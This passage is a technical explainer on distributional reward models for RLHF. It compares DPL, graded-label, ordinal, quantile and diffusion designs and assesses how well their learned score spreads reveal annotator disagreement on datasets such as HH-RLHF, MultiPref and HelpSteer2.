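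Thurstone needed repeated judgements to calculate a win rate for each pair, but many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so a developer never observes a 60–40 split. The network can still learn a spread because it uses the same parameters for every response and tends to give similar texts similar outputs. If detailed answers to dangerous requests win some comparisons and lose others that look much the same, these inconsistent results together raise σ for that kind of answer.

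The spread can be learned only if the network can't predict the individual outcomes. A network that had memorised every vote could fit each one with well-separated means and almost no spread, so training for too long would probably hide disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained for one pass through their full dataset, or two passes when they used half of it. They used a low learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶, falling to a tenth of that) and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

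Setting the correlation to zero is a simplification, because the same annotator judges both responses. Zhang and colleagues later put a correlation term back into the training formula.

### The categorical model

The second DPL variant drops the normal distribution. The network has ten outputs, f₁ to f₁₀, which correspond to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

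p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

To predict a comparison, the model considers all 100 combinations of a score for a and a score for b. It adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which a has the higher score, plus half the probability of ties. The loss when a wins is the negative logarithm of that total:

−log Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) · p_j(b) · w_ij

where w_ij is 1 if i is greater than j, 0 if it is less, and ½ if they are equal.

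Suppose a simplified version has just three scores (0, ½ and 1), and a tie counts as half a win. A divisive response a has a 40% chance of scoring 0 and a 60% chance of scoring 1, while an unremarkable response b has chances of 10%, 80% and 10% of scoring 0, ½ and 1. When a scores 1, it wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.95. When a scores 0, it can only tie, so it wins with probability ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The overall probability that a wins is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The loss is 0.53 if a wins and 0.89 if b does.

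The normal model could match this win rate, but only by describing *a* with a single bell curve centred on a score that no annotator gives. The categorical model can put probability at both ends and none in the middle, so it better fits the split groups that worried Thurstone.

A limitation of this method is that the spread it produces depends partly on a convention, the spacing of the ten scores. The loss depends only on which score is higher, so the spacing has no effect on training, and any other increasing sequence would produce the same predictions. The spacing matters only afterwards, when someone calculates a mean or a variance.

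Siththaranjan and colleagues also added an entropy bonus to make training more stable. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is distributed over the ten scores. It is 0 if one score has all the probability and log 10, or about 2.3, if all ten are equally likely. They subtract 0.1 times the average entropy from the loss, so completely flat distributions lower the loss by about 0.23, a third of the 0.69 loss from a coin-flip prediction. The bonus favours wider distributions even where annotators agree, so some of the spread in a categorical model comes from the bonus rather than from the annotators' choices.

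### A test where the answer is known

Real preference data don't come with the true distribution of utilities, so Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. The hidden context z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the utilities are

- u(a, z) = a, if a is below 0.8
- u(a, z) = 2az, if a is 0.8 or more

The hidden context z affects the utility only when a is above 0.8, where the utility is 2a if z is 1 and zero if z is 0. The expected utility is a both below and above 0.8, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and doesn't show the change.

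The Borda count does change at 0.8. It is the average over z of the alternative's percentile, with ties counted as half.

Take z = 1 first. Utilities then increase with a throughout the range, so the percentile of every alternative is simply a.

When z = 0, the top fifth of the alternatives drop to a utility of zero. An alternative below 0.8 now ranks above all of them as well as above the alternatives with a smaller a, so its percentile is a + 0.2. The alternatives in the top fifth tie with one another at the bottom, at a percentile of 0.1. Averaging the two contexts gives

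- BC(a) = ½ · a + ½ · (a + 0.2) = a + 0.1, if a is below 0.8
- BC(a) = ½ · a + ½ · 0.1 = (a + 0.1)/2, if a is 0.8 or more

| Alternative | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Just below 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

At 0.8, the Borda count falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The alternative with the highest expected utility then has the same Borda count as one with less than half its expected utility. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, so it put most of the top fifth in the middle of the ranking. Its scores alone could not distinguish these alternatives from ones that everybody considers mediocre.

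DPL distinguished the alternatives above 0.8, where hidden context affects the comparisons, by giving them wide distributions. Between two alternatives below 0.8, the higher one always wins, so narrow distributions fit best. An alternative above 0.8 wins half of its comparisons with each alternative below 0.8, whether the lower one is at 0.1 or 0.7. No single score gives a 50% win rate against all of them, but a very wide distribution can come close.

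The test shows that DPL can find hidden context when the alternatives lie on a line, the hidden context affects one continuous block of them, and there is no other noise. None of these favourable conditions holds for responses to real prompts.

It also gives little reason to take the size of the learned spread literally. For alternatives above 0.8, the true standard deviation equals a, so it lies between 0.8 and 1. These alternatives win exactly half the time against every weaker rival, which a normal distribution could match only if it were infinitely wide. The loss of the mean-and-variance model therefore keeps falling as the spread it assigns to them grows relative to the gaps between the lower alternatives. The model assigns the spread to the right alternatives, but the size of that spread depends on when training stops.

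Even in this simple setting, the independence assumption is wrong for some pairs. If two alternatives are both above 0.8, they share the same z. The higher one always wins when z is 1 and ties when z is 0, so it wins 75% of the time overall. A model with the correct distributions but independent draws would predict 62.5%. Only 4% of random pairs have both alternatives above 0.8, so the error has little effect here.

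### One number for a whole dataset

The spread of an individual response can tell a developer which responses to examine. To estimate how much hidden context matters across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted r², the coefficient of determination from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across alternatives, which comes from differences the reward model can predict from the text. The second term in the denominator is the average variance within each alternative's score distribution. r² is 1 when every alternative has a single definite score, and 0 when all alternatives have the same mean score, even if their spreads differ. 1 − r² is the model's estimate of the share of variation due to hidden context.

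In the artificial test, for example, the means of the true utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. An alternative with mean a has a variance of zero if a is below 0.8 and a² if it is above, which averages 0.163 over all alternatives. So r² is 0.083/(0.083 + 0.163), or about 0.34. Hidden context accounts for the other two thirds of the variation, although it affects only a fifth of the alternatives.

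Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves r² unchanged, which is useful because the unit of the scale is arbitrary. But r² depends on which responses are in the dataset. If developers added many responses that everyone strongly dislikes, the variance of the means would rise and r² would go up, even though people disagreed about the original responses as much as before. Comparing r² between datasets is therefore most informative when the responses are similar and only the labelling differs, as when Siththaranjan and colleagues compared models trained on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels and a mixture of the two. Comparing r² between a categorical model and a mean-and-variance model is less useful, because the entropy bonus widens the distributions of only one of them.

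## What other forms can the score distribution take?

Both DPL variants learn only from choices between two responses. One assumes a normal distribution, and the other divides the probability among ten fixed scores. Most later designs also change the labels, using ratings, degrees of preference or several people's judgements of the same response. These labels carry information about the shape of the distribution that a single choice lacks.

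### A normal distribution fitted to graded votes

The mean-and-variance version of DPL discards ties and treats a slight preference like a strong one. Zhang and colleagues kept the normal distribution but trained on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, as before, and restores the correlation ρ from Thurstone's formula. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference between the scores of a and b into labels:

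- between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls the pair tied
- from 0.5 to 1.5, the annotator slightly prefers a
- above 1.5, the annotator significantly prefers a

Negative differences favour b in the same way. The model therefore predicts what share of annotators will choose each of five labels, and training minimises the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares.

Bare choices between two responses with equal means reveal nothing about spread, but graded labels do:

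| Standard deviation of the difference | Tied | Slight, each way | Significant, each way | Loss if all four annotators call it a tie | Loss if two strongly prefer a and two strongly prefer b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 16% | 0.1% | 0.38 | 5.91 |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 23% | 1.62 | 0.79 |

Four ties favour the narrow distribution, and a split between strong preferences in opposite directions favours the wide one. The labels on one pair still can't show which response is divisive, because the prediction uses the spread of the difference in scores, not the spread of each score. Identifying the divisive response requires comparisons with other responses or labels on single responses. For example, the anchor labels of Fang and colleagues record whether a response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds.

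Zhang and colleagues set the correlation ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair tied, multiplied by a constant. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for the constant and kept whichever worked best on development data. If two of four annotators call the pair a tie and the constant is 1, ρ is 0.5. When both standard deviations are 1, this lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 (with no correlation) to 1. The correlation is useful when two responses contain the same controversial passage, because they can tie with each other while each keeps a wide spread. The method is rough, though, because ρ comes from the same labels that the model has to predict. Zhang and colleagues use ρ only in training.

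Some implementation details affect how literally one can take the learned σ. The model adds 0.1 to every standard deviation, so no response can have a spread of zero. It also adds 0.05 to each predicted label probability and rescales, which would reduce the loss of 5.91 in the table to about 2.5. It uses the logistic function instead of the normal curve Φ because this made training more stable. A logistic distribution with scale σ is wider than a normal one with standard deviation σ, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation about 1.8 times the one in the formula.

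The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 are arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes learning them from data, with four cut-offs for five labels. A model that learned both the cut-offs and the spreads would have to keep at least one cut-off fixed, since the scale has no natural unit. A reward model can use graded labels without being distributional. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses labels such as "tied" and "slightly better" as finer training data for a model that still gives each response one score.

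### A probability for each rating

If annotators rate each response separately, a model can predict the ratings directly. Zhang and colleagues' second model does this for the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. It outputs a probability for each rating, and training minimises the KL divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' ratings.

Suppose four annotators give a response 1, 1, 5 and 5. The target is a 50% probability of a 1 and a 50% probability of a 5. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 for this target. It would be zero if all four had given a 3, but also if they had split between 2 and 5, so it detects only the most extreme disagreements.

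If ratings measure utility on a common scale, they also avoid the Borda count, because the mean of the predicted distribution then estimates expected utility. Ratings probably meet this condition only roughly. Two annotators who would make the same choice in every comparison may still rate the same response 3 and 5 because one is stricter, and the spread of the classifier's predicted distribution includes that difference.

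An earlier model used categories chosen by the developer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, sort judgements of a response into six categories and assign each a reward:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The training target is the share of people who put the response in each category. When a new person judges a response that n people have already judged, the shares move 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the new judgement, so the target can follow changes in opinion. A target of exactly 100% becomes 99.9%, and the other 0.1% goes to the next most likely category.

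KL divergence ignores the order of categories, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose 90% of people call a response helpful and harmless, and 10% call it neutral and harmless. Two models both get the 90% right, but the first assigns the other 10% to "not helpful, harmless" and the second assigns it to "not helpful, harmful". The second error is worse, but cross-entropy (which differs from KL divergence only by a constant here) is the same for both. Li and colleagues therefore use an optimal-transport loss, which multiplies each amount of probability moved from a predicted category to an actual one by the difference in reward, and takes the smallest possible total. The loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for the first model and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 for the second.

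"Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss. The model could predict that everyone finds a response helpful but harmful, when everyone finds it harmless but unhelpful, and still have a loss of zero. The reward table can therefore hide conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing one of the two rewards so that they differ would fix this.

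A bigger limitation is that the judgements were simulated. Li and colleagues had no dataset with many people's judgements of each response, so they had a commercial language model label 24,000 responses from HH-RLHF while playing different personas. The resulting distributions represent that language model's predictions of how people would disagree.

### Ratings inferred from choices

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability for each rating but doesn't need ratings as training data. The developer prompts a language model to score a response from 1 to 9, ending the prompt with "Score:". The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the developer can take the probabilities of the nine digits and rescale them to add up to one, without adding a new output layer. The scale stops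 at 9 because 10 would usually take two tokens.

Training then maximises the probability that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The loss is the same as in DPL's categorical variant, except that equal scores count as zero instead of half a win. This matters for similar responses. If two responses have the same distribution, with probability p_i on score i, each has a predicted chance of (1 − Σp_i²)/2 of winning. That is zero if both certainly score 6, and 44% if their probability is spread evenly across all nine scores. In DPL's version, the chance would be 50% in both cases. Every comparison in the data has a winner, so the loss without half wins favours wide distributions for similar responses, even if everyone agrees that both are mediocre.

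The loss also pushes scores to the ends of the scale. An appendix to the paper proves that moving some of the chosen response's probability up one score can never reduce the predicted chance that the chosen response wins, and neither can moving some of the rejected response's probability down one score. A kind of response that always wins therefore moves towards 9, and one that always loses moves towards 1. If a kind of response wins some comparisons and loses others, its distribution stays away from these extremes.

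The researchers tie the scale to absolute quality by adding labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which correspond to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. GPT-4o labels the general data, and people correct the labels where an answer can be checked. The first version of this training counts only score combinations in which both responses fall in their labelled ranges. If the two ranges differ, the loss doesn't depend on where each score falls within its range, so it stops pushing the scores apart. "Region flooding" extends the block of combinations that count into a triangle, so that the loss pushes the scores apart again.

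The paper argues that the nine probabilities can represent disagreement between annotators, but in its example the annotators disagree only about the margin. One labels a pair good and normal and another labels it good and bad, so both pick the same winner. In the Pell Grant example, users disagree about which response is better. The training sets record one chosen response per pair, so the model could learn about this kind of disagreement only from conflicting choices on similar pairs, as DPL does. As future work, the paper suggests letting a response carry several quality labels at once when annotators are inconsistent, which would bring more of the disagreement into the targets.

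### Quantiles instead of probabilities

Another way to describe a distribution is by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of scores fall below. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95, using the pinball loss. For a rating y and a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is

- τ · (y − q), if y is at least q
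- (1 − τ) · (q − y), if y is less than q

At τ = 0.9, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction lies near the top of the ratings. Suppose six annotators rate a response 0.2 and four rate it 0.9. The total losses are:

| Level τ | If q = 0.2 | If q = 0.9 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.78 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 0.2 |
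| 0.9 | 2.52 | 0.42 | 0.9 |

The best estimate is 0.2 for every quantile below the 0.6 level and 0.9 for every quantile above it. The jump at 0.6 shows that there are two groups, with 60% in the lower-scoring group and 40% in the higher-scoring one.

This loss needs absolute ratings. Dorka took them from eight datasets covering 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. A frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters turns each prompt and response into a list of features. A separate linear model then predicts each quantile of each attribute from those features, for a total of 361 linear models.

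The training data usually contain one score per response and attribute, not ten as in the example. The spread therefore has to come from similar responses with different ratings, and it includes anything the linear models fail to predict. Some ratings come from language models rather than people, including those in UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, two of the larger datasets. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting labels to future work, and Zhang and colleagues' classifier is a step in that direction.

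Separate linear models can also give inconsistent quantiles. If the 0.1 quantile is 0.2 + 0.5x for some feature x, and the 0.9 quantile is 0.4 + 0.2x, the two lines cross at x = 0.67. At x = 1 the models predict that 10% of ratings are below 0.7 and 90% are below 0.6, which is impossible. Sorting the quantiles afterwards would restore the order without improving the underlying estimates.

In the second stage, a small gating network combines the 19 attributes by using the prompt to give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It might give readability more weight when the prompt asks for code. Dorka trains the network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score and keeping the quantile models fixed.

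The formula averages the quantiles of the attributes' distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture of those distributions. Suppose every quantile for helpfulness is 0.9, every quantile for safety is 0.1, and the two weights are equal. A mixture would have half its probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1. Averaging puts every quantile at 0.5, so the result has no spread and hides the disagreement between an annotator who cares only about safety and one who cares only about helpfulness. The combined distribution can still have two peaks if ratings of a single attribute are split. A developer has to look at the attributes' separate distributions to see a conflict between them.

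### Turning noise into scores

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier designs for fixing a family of distributions in advance, and says that none of these families can show several peaks. This is true of the normal distribution, but five rating probabilities, 19 quantiles and DPL's categorical variant can all show two peaks. The paper's stronger objections are that categories are coarse and that quantiles can cross and are unstable in the tails.

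Their alternative uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. A frozen language model with 7.5 billion parameters turns the prompt and response into features, and a small network of 12 million parameters, the diffusion head, produces scores. In training, the computer takes a known score r₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

r_t = √ᾱ · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ᾱ runs from almost 1 (nearly all score) to almost 0 (nearly all noise). The head learns to predict the noise from the noisy score, the text features, and the step t, which sets the noise level.

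To score a new response, the head starts from noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible score. Doing this from 32 random starting points gives 32 scores. If similar responses in the training data had ratings of either 0.2 or 0.9, some starting points should lead to scores near 0.2 and others to scores near 0.9. A network trained to predict a single score by minimizing squared error would output something in between. Because the runs happen in parallel, scoring a response takes only about 1.6 times as long as with the ordinary reward model that supplied the frozen part.

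A sample of 32 scores is small for finding minorities. If 5% of the distribution lies in a separate peak, the sample has a 19% chance of missing it entirely.

The samples also don't follow the learned distribution exactly. At each step the head predicts the noise with and without the text features, and Wang and colleagues multiply the difference by 7. A factor of 1 would follow the learned distribution, and larger factors exaggerate the effect of the text. They chose 7 because it ranked responses best on a benchmark. Using 50 or 100 steps instead of ten, which should reproduce a diffusion model's distribution more accurately, made the rankings much worse. These settings are reasonable for choosing the best response, but they call for some caution about the exact shape of the distribution.

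One version of the model learns from ratings on the same 19 attributes that Dorka used, and produces all 19 scores together. In principle, its scores could show that the people who find a response most helpful also find it least safe. But the model can't learn this from its training data, because each example has ratings for only some of the attributes, and the safety ratings come from a dataset that has no helpfulness ratings.

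### Invented targets for pairs

The second version of the diffusion model learns from 273,000 comparisons, which contain no scores to add noise to. Wang and colleagues therefore invent target scores, 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one.

With such targets, the spread of a distribution adds no information beyond the mean, because the win rate determines the whole distribution. If a kind of response wins a share w of its comparisons, its targets are 0.5 with probability w and −0.5 otherwise, which gives a mean of w − 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(w(1 − w)). For example, a win rate of 90% gives a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a win rate of 50% gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

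A response that everyone ranks in the middle beats the worse half of its rivals and loses to the better half. A divisive response might also win half its comparisons, because half of the annotators love it and the rest hate it. Both get the same targets, with equal peaks at 0.5 and −0.5. DPL can tell the two responses apart by the strength of the rivals they beat or lost to, but the invented targets don't depend on the rival.

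Training also includes a Bradley-Terry loss, with half the weight, which does compare the two responses in a pair. It applies to individual score estimates after the noise is removed, not to the whole distributions. Suppose the score difference is 2 in half of the samples and −2 in the other half. The average predicted win rate is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69, the same as for two responses with identical fixed scores. But averaging the losses of the individual samples gives 1.13. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore favours narrow distributions even when wide ones would fit the votes equally well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates a loss on the full distributions.

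Two peaks from the version trained on pairs are therefore poor evidence of hidden context. Wang and colleagues used the version trained on ratings when they compared the model's distributions with repeated human ratings.

The table compares these designs with the two DPL variants.

| Model | Output for each response | Assumed shape | Data needed | Can it show two separate peaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
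| DPL, mean and variance | Mean and standard deviation | Normal | Choices between pairs | No |
| DPL, categorical | 10 probabilities | Any shape over ten fixed scores | Choices between pairs | Yes |
| Mean and variance, trained on all labels | Mean and standard deviation | Normal in theory, logistic in practice | Several annotators' graded preferences for each pair | No |
| Rating classifier | 5 probabilities | Any shape over five ratings | Several people's ratings of each response | Yes |
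| Crowd categories | 6 probabilities | Any shape over six categories with fixed rewards | Many people's judgements of each response (so far simulated) | Yes, unless the categories have the same reward |
| Ordinal model | 9 probabilities | Any shape over the digits 1 to 9 | Choices between pairs, with optional quality labels | Yes |
| Quantile model | 19 quantiles per attribute, then a weighted average | Any shape, in steps of 5% | Ratings of each attribute, and choices to train the gate | Yes for one attribute, but averaging can hide conflicts between attributes |
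| Diffusion model, trained on ratings | 32 samples of 19 scores | None fixed in advance | Ratings of some attributes for each response | Yes |
| Diffusion model, trained on pairs | 32 samples of one score | None fixed in advance, but the targets take only two values | Choices between pairs | Yes, but the targets have two peaks even without disagreement |

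## Does the spread show where hidden context lies?

In tests on real preference data, distributional reward models have detected hidden context fairly clearly across a whole dataset but only weakly in individual responses. These tests need data in which the location of the hidden context is known, so researchers have either created it by mixing two labelling rules or used datasets in which several people judged the same responses.

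### Two labelling rules in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained models on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels, and on both with no record of which objective each label followed. If DPL detects hidden context, r² (the estimated share of variation that the text explains) should be lowest for the models trained on both.

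At first, a model could infer the objective from the prompt, so the objective wasn't hidden context. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary questions and requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. A model trained on both halves could therefore learn to judge responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and all other responses by helpfulness.

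The researchers therefore picked a random half of the dataset and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel it for the opposite objective, using prompts based on Anthropic's instructions to its annotators. For harmlessness, GPT-3.5 chose the more harmful response and the researchers reversed its answer. When it labelled for the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. That isn't far above chance (50%), but Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the annotators at a similar rate.

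| Labels | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both variants, r² is lowest for the mixture. The mean-and-variance model attributes 47% of the variation in the mixture to hidden context, compared with 11% and 23% for the single objectives. The model had no information about which objective applied where. However, the relabelling had made the hidden context stronger than in the original dataset.

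However, an r² of 0.53 comes from mixed labels in one variant and from pure harmlessness labels in the other. The categorical model's values are lower throughout, probably in part because of its entropy bonus. A developer with one dataset and one r² therefore couldn't tell whether the labels were mixed. They would learn more by splitting the data by a suspected variable, such as the labelling team, and checking whether r² rises within each part.

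The higher values also seem inconsistent with how often labellers agree. If scores followed the normal model with equal spreads, two annotators would agree on a random pair with probability ½ + arcsin(r²)/π. An r² of 0.89 gives 85%, far more than the 63% agreement between GPT-3.5 and the annotators. This is probably because r² covers responses to all prompts, whereas each comparison in HH-RLHF is between two responses to the same prompt, which tend to be more alike.

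The comparisons also don't determine how scores vary from one prompt to another. Adding the same constant to the means of both responses to a prompt doesn't affect the loss, but it can change r². Suppose that the means of responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, and that the average variance within each response's distribution is also 1. Then r² is 0.5. If the network also shifts all the means for each prompt by a constant, and these constants have a variance of 2 across prompts, r² rises to 0.75, although the model predicts exactly the same votes. Such shifts can be large in practice. According to *Poolwise* (2026), differences between prompts make up 57% of the variation in the scores of one 70-billion-parameter reward model, but only 2% of the variation in human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

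Two details of the experiment might also have contributed to the mixture's low r². For prompts from each half of HH-RLHF, human labels follow one objective and GPT-3.5's labels follow the other, so the mixture combines two labellers as well as two objectives. The difference in labellers probably matters little, because GPT-3.5 agreed with the annotators about as often as Anthropic's researchers did. The single-objective models also made an extra pass through their data, which gave them more opportunity to memorise inconsistent votes.

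Noise is a more serious alternative explanation. Random labels would lower r², as a second objective does, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that noise can't be distinguished from persistent disagreement using anonymous votes. Noise might even explain why r² is lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, because someone asked to pick the more harmful of two innocuous answers has little basis for choosing. A useful control would be to randomly flip some labels in a single-objective set and measure how far r² falls.

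The paper also gives an example of the spread for individual responses, using a prompt that asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean than a refusal, but also a wider spread, as it should if one labelling rule favours the article and the other favours the refusal. Researchers need several people's judgements of each pair to find out how often the spread correctly reflects such conflicts.

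### Pairs that divide real annotators

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained separate reward models for each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and held out 500 pairs from each for testing. The task was to rank the test pairs so that those with significantly diverging preferences came first.

Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-diverging one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random ranking has 0.5. Below 0.5, the ranking tends to be backwards.

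The researchers used a different ranking rule for each type of model:

- For models with a single score, a smaller gap between the two scores counted as a sign of divergence.
- For mean-and-variance models, they calculated |μ_a − μ_b| − λ(σ_a + σ_b), where a lower value indicates divergence. They tuned λ on 500 other pairs.
- For the rating classifier, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

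| Model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 0.40 | – |
| Mean and variance, original DPL loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss on all labels | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rating classifier | – | 0.65 |

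Skywork and Nemotron are published reward models that give a single score. Both had trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so the researchers tested them only on MultiPref.

The single-score models do no better than chance because a small gap between two scores can mean either that people disagree or that they all find the two responses equally good. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict average ratings in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they substantially disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. A small gap is therefore better evidence of a tie than of a dispute. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a related result for a subset of MultiPref, where expert and crowd majorities picked opposite winners in 9% of comparisons. The two groups diverged about as often when the language models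 being compared were far apart in quality as when they were close.

Distributional models can in principle tell a tie from a dispute, and the table suggests they do so to some extent. But an AUROC of 0.62 or 0.65 is modest. Suppose the ranking values of diverging and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and 11% of pairs diverge, as in MultiPref under the strict definition. A developer who reviewed the top 100 of 1,000 pairs would find about 20 diverging ones at an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 11 in a random 100. At 0.65, with HelpSteer2's 15%, the developer would find about 30 instead of 15. This would save some reviewing time, but most of the flagged pairs would be false alarms and most of the disputes would go unflagged.

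The estimates are also imprecise. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs are diverging, that is only about 55 pairs, and the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. The original DPL loss's AUROC of 0.55 could easily be due to chance, especially as that model was poor at predicting which response annotators preferred. The rating classifier's 0.65 is much harder to explain by chance.

The advantage on MultiPref may also be smaller than it looks. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60, so a developer who treated large gaps between Nemotron's scores as a sign of hidden context would have done almost as well as one who used the best distributional model. Nobody would have guessed this direction in advance, but a developer could have learned it from the 500 pairs used to tune λ. The distributional models have a clearer advantage on HelpSteer2, where reversing the Bradley-Terry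 rankings would give only about 0.52.

Fang and colleagues found that the learned spread was strongly correlated with the learned mean in a mean-and-variance model trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons. The spread may therefore add little information beyond the mean.

Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, though. Four annotators are a small sample, and a pair that divides people in general may not divide those four. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset split the population 75–25 and the other half split it 90–10. If each annotator picks a winner, four annotators will all agree on 32% of the more divisive pairs and disagree on 34% of the less divisive ones. Even a model that knew the true split for every pair would reach an AUROC of only 0.67 on these labels. Real data have a wider range of splits, so the maximum is probably higher, but it is still well below 1.

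Other estimates of label quality support the same conclusion. *Poolwise* estimates the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.62 for helpfulness, measured against the other raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each MultiPref annotator and finds an average of 0.65, with most scores between 0.5 and 0.8. These scores are hard to interpret because an annotator with unusual but stable tastes can look much like a careless one.

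Zhang and colleagues also used the rating classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model judges other models' responses. They scored responses from the five top-ranked models, averaged the scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. The responses to 21 of these prompts (42%) differed over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 of the 50 prompts were underspecified. We can't say exactly how much the classifier helped without a random sample of prompts for comparison. But differences over whether to comply or refuse accounted for only 4% of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, so 42% is probably well above the usual rate. Finding these prompts matters because the benchmark's judge preferred the response that complied in all 21 cases.

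### Comparing the shape with human ratings

A standard deviation doesn't show whether people form two camps or hold a broad range of opinions, so Wang and colleagues compared the whole distribution from their diffusion model with the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, which they put on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses have ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24% have both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness are almost the same. Disagreement is less common for some attributes, such as harmlessness, on which MultiPref annotators agreed completely in 87% of cases.

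Wang and colleagues used three measures of the distance between the model's distribution and the raters' distribution:

- The Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL divergence.
- The L1 distance adds up the differences in probability over the five ratings. Half of it is the share of probability on the wrong ratings.

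As a baseline, they gave every response the same distribution, namely the overall distribution of ratings in the dataset.

| | Helpfulness, diffusion model | Helpfulness, same for all | Correctness, diffusion model | Correctness, same for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Lower scores mean a closer match to the human ratings. The diffusion model scores better than the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness, but the baseline scores better on two of them for correctness. The measures can give different results because only the Wasserstein distance, like the optimal-transport loss of Li and colleagues, penalizes small errors less than large ones. For correctness, the diffusion model therefore seems to put probability near the right ratings more often than exactly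 on them.

Even for helpfulness, the L1 distance means that about 45% of the model's probability is on the wrong ratings, compared with 51% for the baseline. The 45% overstates the model's error, because a handful of ratings is only a rough guide to what people in general would say. In the extreme case where all five possible ratings are equally likely and four people rate the response, the true distribution itself would have an average L1 distance of 0.82 from their ratings.

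More seriously, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spread. The diffusion model could beat the baseline just by predicting which responses are good, without predicting which are divisive. Wang and colleagues included a second baseline that gives each response a single score, but it has no spread, and its Wasserstein distances were 1.03 and 1.00. A fairer test would centre a distribution of fixed width on the diffusion model's mean for each response. If that did as well, the varying spread would add nothing.

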